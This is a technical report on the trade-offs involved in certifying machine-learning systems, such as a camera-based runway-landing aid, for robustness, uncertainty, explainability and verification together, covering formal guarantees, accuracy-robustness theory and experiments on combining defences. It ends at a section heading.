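# Trade-offs when certifying robustness, uncertainty, explainability and verification together

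## The four properties and what it means to certify them

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. When such software helps to fly an aircraft, brake a car or read a medical scan, regulators and customers want assurance before it goes into service, and a good average score on past data is not enough. They commonly ask for four things. Predictions should remain reliable when inputs are disturbed (robustness). The model should come with an accurate estimate of how wrong it may be (uncertainty). People should be able to find out why it produced a given output (explainability). Someone should be able to prove or test that it meets its specification (verification). Meeting all four together is harder than meeting each alone, because a step that secures one can weaken another. For instance, training a network to withstand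 noise can change how well its stated confidence matches its error rate.

### A camera that finds the runway

Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, developed a visual landing system for small aircraft, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through as a use case in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The system is designed for daytime landings on hard-surface runways in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple computing units whose weights are adjusted during training, finds runways in the image, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, the system gives the aircraft's position relative to that runway and its deviation from the planned glide slope, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. Every output comes with an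 uncertainty and a validity flag.

On robustness, an authority would ask whether the computed position stays stable when the camera adds noise, when there is snow or fog, or when somebody has constructed an image to mislead the network. On uncertainty, it would ask how often the true position lies inside the margin the system gives, such as ten metres, and whether the validity flag drops when it should. On explainability, it would ask whether the pilot can see in time what the guidance is based on, and whether an investigator can find out after an accident why the network put the runway where it did. On verification, it would ask what the manufacturer has proved, what it has only tested, and whether the tests cover every condition in which pilots may use the system. EASA (2026) suggests similar questions in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for aviation authorities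 in Asia and the Pacific, and adds that its themes are most useful "considered together, rather than as separate checklists".

### Certification and certificates

According to the definition that *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* adopts (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), certification means that an independent body confirms in writing that a product, service or process meets the requirements set for it. In the process that *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* describes (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023), a certification authority specifies the property to be certified, the target that should have it, and a plan for collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory carries out the plan, and the authority uses the evidence to decide whether to grant the certificate.

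Anisetti and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that has to keep working while an attacker tampers with its input data. The laboratory finds no planted samples in the training set and neither of two hardening techniques in the training code. It then sends the detector manipulated malware. The detector should catch more than 95 per cent of it but catches none, so it fails. Anisetti and colleagues also describe a problem that older software did not pose. The confidentiality of a database can be defined without saying how to check it, but robustness, explainability and the other properties have no agreed definitions, and a usable definition has to include the check. For robustness, it has to specify which disturbances the system must withstand and how they are produced.

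In machine-learning research, a certificate is a technical guarantee, proved or statistical, that a given model has a stated property under stated assumptions. It does not have to come from an independent party; the engineer who trained the model can compute it. An applicant can include such a certificate as evidence in a certification file, but the file needs much more. EASA, for example, asks for a check that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer has not altered the properties established earlier. Rounding the weights to save memory produces a slightly different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the rounded version.

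Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use "certification" more loosely in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, among others. Their certification need not involve an outside authority. They distinguish two routes. Under process-based certification, which most present standards use, the assurance comes from the developer having followed a prescribed way of working. Under property-based certification, the applicant shows instead that the product has a predefined set of properties, and the hard part is to show that the set covers everything that matters. The group proposes eight such properties, which it considers jointly necessary but not sufficient. They include robustness, explainability and verifiability but not uncertainty, which the white paper treats at length as a problem of probabilistic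 assessment. Conflicts between properties are plainest under the property-based route, because the applicant has to show that one finished model has all of them at once.

In European aviation, the requirements are still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them by September, and that a second proposal would follow for individual fields of aviation.

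### Robustness: one answer throughout a ball

Let f be a classifier, a function that assigns a label to each input x. It is robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x′ that satisfy the inequality form a ball around x. For a system that outputs numbers, such as a runway position, the corresponding condition is that the output changes by no more than an agreed tolerance anywhere in the ball. Delseny and colleagues call this local robustness and distinguish it from global robustness, the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. EASA makes a different distinction, between the "stability" of a trained model under ordinary sensor noise and its "robustness" in adverse conditions. Both concern predictions, and the ball captures only those aspects that involve small changes in the input.

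The double bars stand for a distance, which the analyst has to choose. Under the maximum norm, ε limits the change to each pixel separately. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can count the same as a faint change to all of them. Neither norm agrees well with people's judgments of image similarity.

A proof of local robustness shows that no perturbation within a ball of radius ε around one input can change the network's label, whether it comes from an attacker or from improbable sensor noise. The guarantee does not extend to the next camera frame. It also does not cover the same runway in fog, which shifts most pixels by much more than the ε of a typical proof. The proof also does not show that the label is correct, since a network could mistake a taxiway for a runway at every point in the ball.

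Most papers report certified robustness, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation of size ε changes the prediction. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test frames correctly, a verifier proves 700 of these safe, and a search for harmful perturbations succeeds on another 120 of them. Certified robustness is then 70 per cent, but the network's true robustness on these frames lies between 70 and 78 per cent, because 80 frames have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The figure therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. It also does not measure robustness on inputs unlike those in the test set.

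### Randomised smoothing

Proofs that work through a network's layers need much more computation as the network grows. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels the network gives to images. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label. This procedure defines a smoothed classifier g.

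Let p be the probability that the original network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, when p exceeds one half, g keeps its label for every input within Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. (The formula treats all other labels together as a single rival with probability 1 − p; if the runner-up is known to be weaker, the radius grows.) With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

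If the input moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the inputs that receive the winning label are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift is straight towards the other side. The winning share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.61, which is still a majority. A shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, so the guarantee covers only smaller shifts.

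A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly across them changes each by about 0.012, or three steps on the usual scale of 255. In an image with a million numbers, the same perturbation would change each by about a sixth of a step, although larger images often tolerate more noise.

Since nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, the method estimates it from samples and puts a lower confidence bound into the formula. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. The certificate is therefore statistical and holds with a chosen confidence over the random draws. Like other local certificates, it covers only a ball around one input. It also applies to g, and the network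 that the manufacturer originally trained may not have the same property, so the aircraft would have to run the voting procedure in flight for the guarantee to apply there.

### Uncertainty: calibration and coverage

Researchers usually separate uncertainty that comes from noise in the data, which more examples will not remove, from uncertainty that comes from training on too few examples. Neither has a known correct value for a given image, so an assessor can only check uncertainty estimates over many cases. There are two standard ways to do this.

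Calibration means agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. In symbols, with X a random input, Y its true label and q any confidence level,

P(Y = f(X) | stated confidence is q) = q.

If a network is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 runway detections it reports with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated network can still be of little use. If it is right on 90 per cent of all frames and reports 90 per cent confidence on every frame, it is perfectly calibrated, but the pilot cannot use its confidence to tell which frames to distrust.

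Coverage applies to models that output a set of labels, or an interval, in place of one answer. A rule C that assigns a set to each input has coverage of at least 1 − α if

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to choose the size of these sets. It achieves the stated coverage for practically any model, provided that new data resemble the held-out data. For the landing system, the set could be a band around the estimated runway threshold that contains the true threshold 95 per cent of the time. Very wide bands would also achieve this, so a coverage figure means little unless the size of the sets is reported with it.

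Both guarantees are averages over a distribution, so they can hold even when performance is poor on some kinds of input. If one frame in ten shows haze, coverage of 99 per cent in clear air and 59 per cent in haze still averages 95 per cent, although haze is where the pilot most needs the band to be right. Neither calibration nor coverage guarantees anything about the particular frame on the screen, and both can fail when the system flies to an airport unlike those in the data. A robustness certificate, by contrast, holds whatever the distribution, but only within a ball around one input.

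### Explainability: faithfulness and stability

Delseny and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which people can come to understand a model's behaviour, and they note that this requires different things for different people. A pilot needs to understand enough to take over from the system if necessary, while an engineer investigating a fault needs much more detail and has more time to study it. Some models can be explained directly. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and listing them gives a complete explanation. Neural networks can't be explained this way, so engineers add explanations afterwards. For images, a common form is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output.

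Whether such a map deserves trust depends on two measurable qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. One way to test it is to blank out the pixels with the highest scores, run the network again, and see whether its output falls further than it does after blanking out the same number of pixels at random. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If E(x) is the map for input x, a usual measure is the largest value of

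‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

over inputs x′ in a small ball around x; the lower it is, the more stable the explanation. The two come apart easily. A map that highlights the centre of the image whatever the picture shows is perfectly stable, and tells the pilot nothing about the network.

The evidence for faithfulness is weaker than any available for robustness or coverage. A score from the blanking test is an average over test images, and it depends on what replaces the missing pixels. A frame with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall partly because the image is unusual. The underlying problem, as Tambon and colleagues point out, is that an opaque model often has no known correct explanation to compare with. Some recent methods do prove a narrower claim, that holding certain pixels fixed also fixes the prediction. A stability bound covers a region around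 one input, as a robustness certificate does. Neither the blanking score nor the stability bound tests whether a pilot can understand the map in the seconds available.

### Verification, and what it means to lose it

Robustness, calibration and stability are properties of a model, whereas verification is the activity of establishing, by proof or by test, that a model meets a specification. A change to training can reduce a model's robustness. It can also raise or lower the model's verifiability, meaning how readily a given proof or test method can establish a property of the model.

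Whether a model has a property is separate from whether a verifier can prove it. For example, a program that outputs 0 for every x and one that outputs x − x compute the same function, so they are equally robust. But a simple verifier that works out the range of each term and then combines the ranges finds only that, for x between −1 and 1, the second program's output lies between −2 and 2. It cannot prove that the output is constant, though a verifier that cancels the terms can. Verifiability therefore depends on both the model and the verification method, and a better method can restore verifiability that was lost when the model changed.

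Proof has worked best where engineers can write the specification in terms of the inputs. Delseny and colleagues describe ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A neural network of about 3 megabytes replaces 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. Using Reluplex, a solver for networks whose units pass on positive values and otherwise output zero, researchers proved, for example, that the network issues no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Such a proof covers a whole region of inputs rather than a small ball around one example, though like any proof it establishes only what the specification states. It depends on having only a few physical quantities as inputs, such as distance and bearing. Nobody knows how to specify the set of all images that contain a runway, which is one reason EASA judges that formal methods for robustness appear,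 for now, "limited to local evaluations".

Neural networks are also difficult to test. Almost any image causes a network to execute all its code, so code coverage, the traditional measure of how much code the tests have exercised, reaches 100 per cent immediately and is uninformative. Large test campaigns also need an automatic source of correct answers, which for images tends to be another learned model or a simulator whose realism is open to question. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the assurance of a neural network in practice often consists of measuring its performance on held-out data. If a model makes no errors on n independent test cases that are typical of those it will meet in service, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand frames without an error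 therefore support a rate of about three in ten thousand. Supporting a rate of one in a billion, the order of magnitude that aviation attaches to catastrophic failures per flight hour, would take about three billion error-free trials.

### A field that studied its parts separately

Tambon and colleagues reviewed the literature from January 2015 to September 2020, with transport as their main concern. They narrowed 13,464 search results to 217 papers, which they sorted under six headings: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error without dangerous actions), and direct proposals for a certification process. Robustness and verification were the most studied. Only 14 papers proposed a way to certify a whole system, and hardly any of those included a detailed practical case. About a fifth of the datasets came from aviation or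 driving, while small benchmark images of digits, animals and vehicles were the most common.

Tambon and colleagues found that the main topics were "mainly studied separately". Most papers covered only one category, although a system in service would need all of them to work together. Tambon and colleagues called for studies of the connections and trade-offs, and named several that they suspected but had not measured. Networks trained to resist attack might have clearer saliency maps, since trivial features of the image can no longer sway them, but such networks also need more capacity, which makes them harder to interpret. Training methods for robustness and for uncertainty each add their own terms to the loss function, and nobody had established how those terms behave in combination. Verification tools had mostly been used to check robustness, but might also be used on explanations and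 uncertainty once somebody had formalised what to check. Tambon and colleagues also judged that only robustness had rigorous formal guarantees, which understates the work on uncertainty, because conformal prediction had a coverage theorem well before 2015.

Research since then has mostly addressed the properties in pairs. Researchers have built prediction sets that keep their coverage when an attacker perturbs the input, and have proved statements about explanations. Much of the work on the runway problem still addresses one property at a time. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) deals with uncertainty, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* deals with the internal features a network computes when it estimates runway position from an image. The shortage of aviation data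 has eased, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) provides datasets and a benchmark for autonomous landing. Studies that measure all four properties on one model, before and after a change meant to improve one of them, are still hard to find.

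## What makes two requirements conflict

Most evidence of trade-offs comes from comparing a model before and after a change that improves one property and harms another. This comparison does not show whether a different model could do well on both. To find out, one has to determine which models are achievable.

### Achievable models and the Pareto front

Suppose a manufacturer trains four networks to detect runways and measures each one's accuracy on ordinary frames and under attack, when someone may alter every frame slightly to mislead the network. Network A scores 97 per cent on ordinary frames and 40 per cent under attack, B scores 94 and 65, C scores 93 and 60, and D scores 88 and 72. B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A, B and D make up the Pareto front, the models for which any gain on one measure means a loss on the other. If the specification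 requires 95 per cent on ordinary frames and 60 per cent under attack, A meets the first requirement, the other three meet the second, and none meets both.

In general, let M be the set of achievable models, and let s and t be scores for two properties. The requirements s(f) ≥ a and t(f) ≥ b conflict in M if M contains a model that meets the first and a model that meets the second, but no model that meets both. The point (a, b) then lies beyond the front. A trade-off does not always create a conflict. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by three points, which does no harm if the specification requires only 90 per cent.

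Whether two requirements conflict depends on which models M includes. The widest choice is every function from images to labels. Narrower choices are the networks of a fixed size, the networks that a given training procedure finds with the available data, and the networks for which a given verifier can complete its proof. Each restriction may remove the last model that meets both requirements, and the remedy depends on which restriction removed it.

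*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best, typically 1 to 3 per cent. Developers often produce such a set without intending to, and can select a model from it for another property with almost no loss of accuracy. But a collection of models can have different properties from a single model. A single small decision tree reveals little about its training data but is easy to fool. An operator who keeps many near-optimal trees can switch to another when an attacker defeats the one in use, but each additional tree that becomes public reveals more about the data. Anyone who claims that two requirements conflict therefore has to specify whether the certified product is one model or several.

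### Five situations that can look like a conflict

Two requirements conflict inherently when no function can meet both for the given task. More data, larger networks and better training therefore cannot help. The applicant has to relax a requirement or change the task, for instance by adding a second sensor.

Often, though, a model that meets both requirements exists and current training methods do not find it. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, but the loss may reward the wrong features, or the search may end at a poor solution. Better training would resolve the conflict, but a team with a certification deadline may not be able to wait for it.

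Two requirements can also conflict because of the method used to certify one of them. Certified training, for example, makes a network easier to prove robust but usually reduces its accuracy. *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2023) examines a conflict between proof of ownership and robustness. The owner of a network can train it to give a chosen wrong label to any image that carries a hidden pattern, called a watermark, and can later use that response to identify a stolen copy. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, suppresses such responses. Szyller and Asokan relaxed the settings of both protections but found no balance that preserved the two. Redesigning the ownership check removed its conflict with privacy-preserving training but not its conflict with robustness. In *Combining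 Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) report that adversarial training does work alongside an ownership check that looks for traces of the owner's training data in the suspect network, so robustness and provable ownership can coexist when the check doesn't rely on a watermark.

Two properties may also compete for data, model capacity or computing time, a conflict that a larger budget can resolve. Labelled frames held back for conformal prediction can't be used for training. Adversarial training is slow because it searches for a harmful perturbation at every step, and the network needs more capacity to fit the altered images as well as the originals. It may also need more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for a simple kind of data, that learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. Tsipras, Santurkar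 and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a single classifier can be both if there is unlimited such data.

Finally, the properties may be independent, so that a certificate for one gives no information about the other. If someone replaces the stated confidences of a certifiably robust network with arbitrary numbers but keeps its labels, the robustness certificate still holds because it concerns only the labels, while calibration can become arbitrarily bad. Researchers have proved that explanations can likewise be wrong even when every check on the predictions succeeds. A network can have both properties, but the assessor needs separate evidence for each.

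A single model that meets both requirements rules out an inherent conflict. Establishing a conflict requires a proof that no function can meet both, because even after many failed attempts to train such a model, another method may succeed. Such proofs exist mainly for artificial tasks.

### A task in which high accuracy excludes robustness

The best-developed theory concerns robustness and ordinary accuracy. Accuracy is not among the four properties, but none of the four is worth much without it. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the two provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature:

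- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95 per cent of the time, and a single weak feature does so 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier trained to maximise accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

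An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Together, the weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite label, and their average is right only 0.13 per cent of the time. The same change is far too small to turn a strong feature of +1 into −1.

Could a cleverer classifier use the weak features and still resist the attack? The proof that it cannot rests on comparing attacked inputs with ordinary ones. Let u be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature disagrees with it, both averaged over the two labels. Then

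ordinary error = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Consider an attacked input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. Its weak features now follow the pattern for −1. An ordinary input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature has exactly the same distribution, so the classifier has no means of telling the two apart, and whatever answer is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracy on attacked inputs of this type therefore equals its error rate v on the ordinary inputs they resemble. By the same reasoning, its accuracy is u on attacked inputs whose strong feature disagrees with the label, since these resemble ordinary inputs of the opposite label with every feature in agreement. Altogether,

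accuracy under attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u.

Suppose ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, so that p·u + (1 − p)·v ≤ δ. Multiplying both sides by p/(1 − p) gives

p²·u/(1 − p) + p·v ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, and the left-hand side is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. Hence

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, while one with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy can have at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95 per cent, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. The Pareto front therefore runs from nearly 100 per cent ordinary accuracy with almost no robust accuracy to 95 per cent on both.

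The derivation assumes nothing about training, network size or the amount of data, so the conflict is inherent for any specification beyond that front. The conflict does depend on the adversary's strength. If ε is only 0.01, the worst attack moves the average of the weak features from three standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary to two. The averaging classifier is then still correct 97.7 per cent of the time, and it is more accurate than the strong feature both with and without the attack.

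On the same task, ordinary training can also fail to find a robust classifier when one exists. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear classifier, with η slightly larger and p at most 0.975. Minimising its ordinary loss gives more than 99 per cent accuracy without an attack but less than 1 per cent under attack, although a classifier with accuracy p in both cases exists. Minimising the loss on the worst perturbed inputs finds that classifier, so an applicant who needs robustness on such a task has to train for it.

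### Natural error and boundary error

A decomposition by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, helps to locate the loss. An input counts towards the robust error if some perturbation of size at most ε leads to a wrong label. This can happen in two ways. The classifier may be wrong before anybody touches the input (natural error), or it may be right there but have its decision boundary within distance ε (boundary error). The two cases exclude each other, so

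robust error = natural error + boundary error.

In the earlier example of 1,000 test frames, the natural error is 10 per cent. The boundary error is between 12 and 20 per cent, depending on the 80 undecided frames, so the robust error is between 22 and 30 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a line from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so this classifier's boundary error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time and never changes its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50 per cent. The robustness requirement is arguably unreasonable here, because it asks for a constant answer across a ball in which the correct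 answer changes. This is why one should check real data for balls of radius ε that reach from one class into another.

The decomposition alone does not establish a trade-off, because nothing in it prevents both errors from being zero. It does suggest how to train. If f(x) is a score whose sign gives the label, and φ is a penalty that falls as its argument grows, the method of Zhang and colleagues, called TRADES, minimises the average of

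φ(f(x)·y) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where the maximum runs over all x′ in the ball around x. The first term rewards a correct label. The second rewards agreement between x and its neighbours, which pushes the boundary away from the data. A small λ favours robustness and a large one favours accuracy, so developers can use it to choose a position between the two. TRADES reached about 57 per cent accuracy under attack in a setting where a set of earlier defences had reached at most about 47. Measured robustness thus depends heavily on the training method, and a curve drawn through today's models need not be the true front.

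### Whether real images behave this way

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained some networks normally and others adversarially, then attacked both kinds. The first column below gives the largest change the attacker may make to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The other columns are percentages.

| Largest change | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, adversarial training |
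|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 92.2 | 89.6 | 1.0 | 69.9 |
| 4 steps | 92.2 | 86.5 | 0.1 | 57.8 |
| 8 steps | 92.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

The last two columns are upper limits on robustness, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8 steps recovered about five points of ordinary accuracy and lost about four under attack. Adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary accuracy, however. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range, it raised accuracy under attack from 29 to 95 per cent and left ordinary accuracy at 99.4 per cent, no lower than before. When training images were scarce, it improved ordinary accuracy on digits, because the altered images served as extra examples.

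An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues provides some direct evidence that weak features matter on real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight on pixels with very little correlation to the label, whereas adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the best-correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training had, and adding weaker pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness. The experiment shows the mechanism in simple models, but does not show that every possible classifier must make the same trade-off.

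Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classifiers need not sacrifice accuracy for robustness on common image collections. They measured the smallest distance, in the maximum norm, between two images of different classes. In CIFAR-10 it is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the customary limit on perturbations, ε, is 0.031 (8/255). Three other collections also had gaps of more than twice the usual ε. If all images of different classes, including those not yet photographed, are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the class with the nearest image. An image perturbed by at most ε stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class, so its label cannot change and the classifier makes no errors, with or without an attack.

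The argument proves that a classifier exists but does not show how to train it. The ideal classifier uses every possible image of each class, while a real one has only the training set, where the image nearest to a new one often belongs to a different class. Yang and colleagues attributed the observed losses to training methods that either do not make the function smooth enough or generalise poorly to new images. In their experiments, dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that leading models might depend on fragile features even where an accurate and robust classifier exists.

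*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows when accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, for classes that follow normal distributions of equal spread. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. When one class is rarer, no classifier is best at both, however much data or computing power is available. Suppose, in one dimension, that the classes have means −2 and +2 and variance 1, and that the positive class makes up a tenth of the data. The most accurate boundary is at 0.55, shifted towards the rare class. An adversary with ε = 1 in effect brings the means to −1 and +1, which moves the best boundary further, to 1.10. Using this second boundary lowers the robust error from 8.7 to 7.0 per cent but raises the ordinary error from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. The conflict is small, but when nobody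 attacks, the more robust boundary misses more than twice as many rare cases. This matters in safety work because the dangerous class is often the rare one.

*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) gives a more general result that assumes nothing about the shape of the data. For any classifier, the sum of the ordinary error and the robust error is at least the probability that an input lies within ε of the classifier's own decision boundary. The classifier gives two different labels within the ε-ball around such an input, and at least one of them is wrong. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy if every nearly optimal classifier has its boundary close to much of the data. Whether this condition holds depends on the dataset, and Bahmani warns against generalising from special cases such as normal distributions.

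For standard image collections at the customary ε, measured distances suggest that images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Most of the accuracy lost there is therefore better explained by current training methods, which need a lot of data and network capacity, than by an inherent conflict. This is not proof, because closer pairs may exist outside the sample, and unequal classes may also cause small inherent losses. The inference also does not apply to every task. A distant runway may occupy only a few faint pixels, so that frames with and without it differ by less than 2ε, and fog changes an image by far more than 8 steps. An applicant can look for such cases by measuring the distance between the nearest frames with different labels. If two such frames are closer than 2ε, no classifier can be right throughout the ε-balls around both, and the specification has to be relaxed for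 those frames.

### Evidence from many pairs of defences

Apart from the interaction between accuracy and robustness, most of what is known about how requirements interact comes from experiments. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed how seven defences affect eight risks. The defences include adversarial training, privacy-preserving training, fairness constraints and explanations, and the risks range from misleading inputs to attacks that reveal training data. They conjecture that most side effects of a defence arise through overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. Memorisation is how much including a single record in the training set changes the probability that the model labels that record correctly.

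Duddu and colleagues reviewed the literature for factors that influence these two quantities, such as training set size, model capacity and the data's distance from the decision boundary. For each factor, they noted whether it rises or falls with a defence and with a risk. If a defence and a risk move in the same direction with a shared factor, the defence probably increases the risk. Adversarial training, for instance, widens the difference between a model's behaviour on its training records and its behaviour on other records. Attackers use that difference to infer whether a person's record was in the training set, and experiments confirm that adversarial training helps them.

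The survey also tested two previously untested predictions. The first was that fairness constraints would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output. With 10 input attributes, the constraints raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, but with 20 or 30 they made little or no difference, as the factors implied. The second was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training set. When the model had 15 attributes, an attacker using only explanations could tell with up to 81 per cent accuracy whether women made up 50 or 10 per cent of the set. With 35 attributes, an attacker using the same type of explanation could only guess.

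Two successes in two cases are weak evidence, and Duddu and colleagues chose these cases partly because they already had the code. They acknowledge that their framework identifies correlations, not causes. When shared factors point in opposite directions, an expert has to decide which one dominates. They found no shared factor for one of the interactions most relevant to certification, the effect of releasing explanations on an attacker's ability to mislead the model, so the framework gives no prediction for it. Experiments show that explanations make such attacks easier, since they reveal where the decision boundary lies.

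The later paper by Duddu and colleagues addresses the more practical question of whether two existing defences can be combined without changing either. Their method, Def\Con, compares one defence with another applied after it, and needs no experiments.

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it then overwrites the earlier one. Otherwise they are compatible.
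2. If they act at different stages, the user asks whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness of the model, as a watermark relies on the model's readiness to learn a hidden pattern.
3. If it does, and the later defence removes that weakness, the two conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

Duddu and colleagues tested 30 previously untested pairs of defences on small pictures of clothing and of faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence performed worse than it did alone on either dataset. Def\Con was right on 27 pairs, and a simpler rule, which predicts a conflict whenever two defences act at the same stage, was right on 18. Always answering "compatible" would have been right on 22 pairs but would have missed all 8 conflicts, of which Def\Con identified 5. Def\Con's three errors were all missed conflicts, which are more dangerous for an assessor than false alarms. Adjusting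 the settings later removed one of these errors.

In one missed conflict, pruning a network made it less robust. After adversarial training, the experimenters deleted some of the network's units to remove any hidden response an attacker might have planted. Accuracy under attack fell from 77 to 46 per cent on images of clothing and from 37 per cent to zero on faces, and no setting they tried avoided the conflict. Developers also prune networks to fit them onto small computers, so the result supports EASA's demand for fresh checks after a trained model is converted. Even so, Duddu and colleagues caution that an observed conflict does not prove that two defences are fundamentally incompatible. Proving that would require a theoretical analysis.

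Duddu and colleagues counted adversarial training and explanations as compatible, although the explanation error rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on clothing while falling from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces. This error measures whether the pixel scores add up to the change in the model's output relative to a blank image, not whether the explanations are stable or useful to a person. Duddu and colleagues also combined defences in threes. *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), from Aalto University's Secure Systems Group, describes this as a first in the literature. When they added an ownership watermark to adversarial training and explanations, robustness and the watermark held up, but the explanation error on clothing was 0.96, eight times its value for explanations alone. Checking properties in pairs can therefore miss a loss that appears only when all of them are present.

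Both studies cover robustness and explainability, which is only one of the six possible pairs among this report's four properties. Neither covers uncertainty. The Def\Con paper mentions calibration only as a way to equalise treatment between demographic groups, and its experiments do not test it. Neither study treats formal verification as a property that a defence might damage, and the Def\Con experiments measure robustness with attacks rather than proofs.

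## Robustness and the ability to prove it

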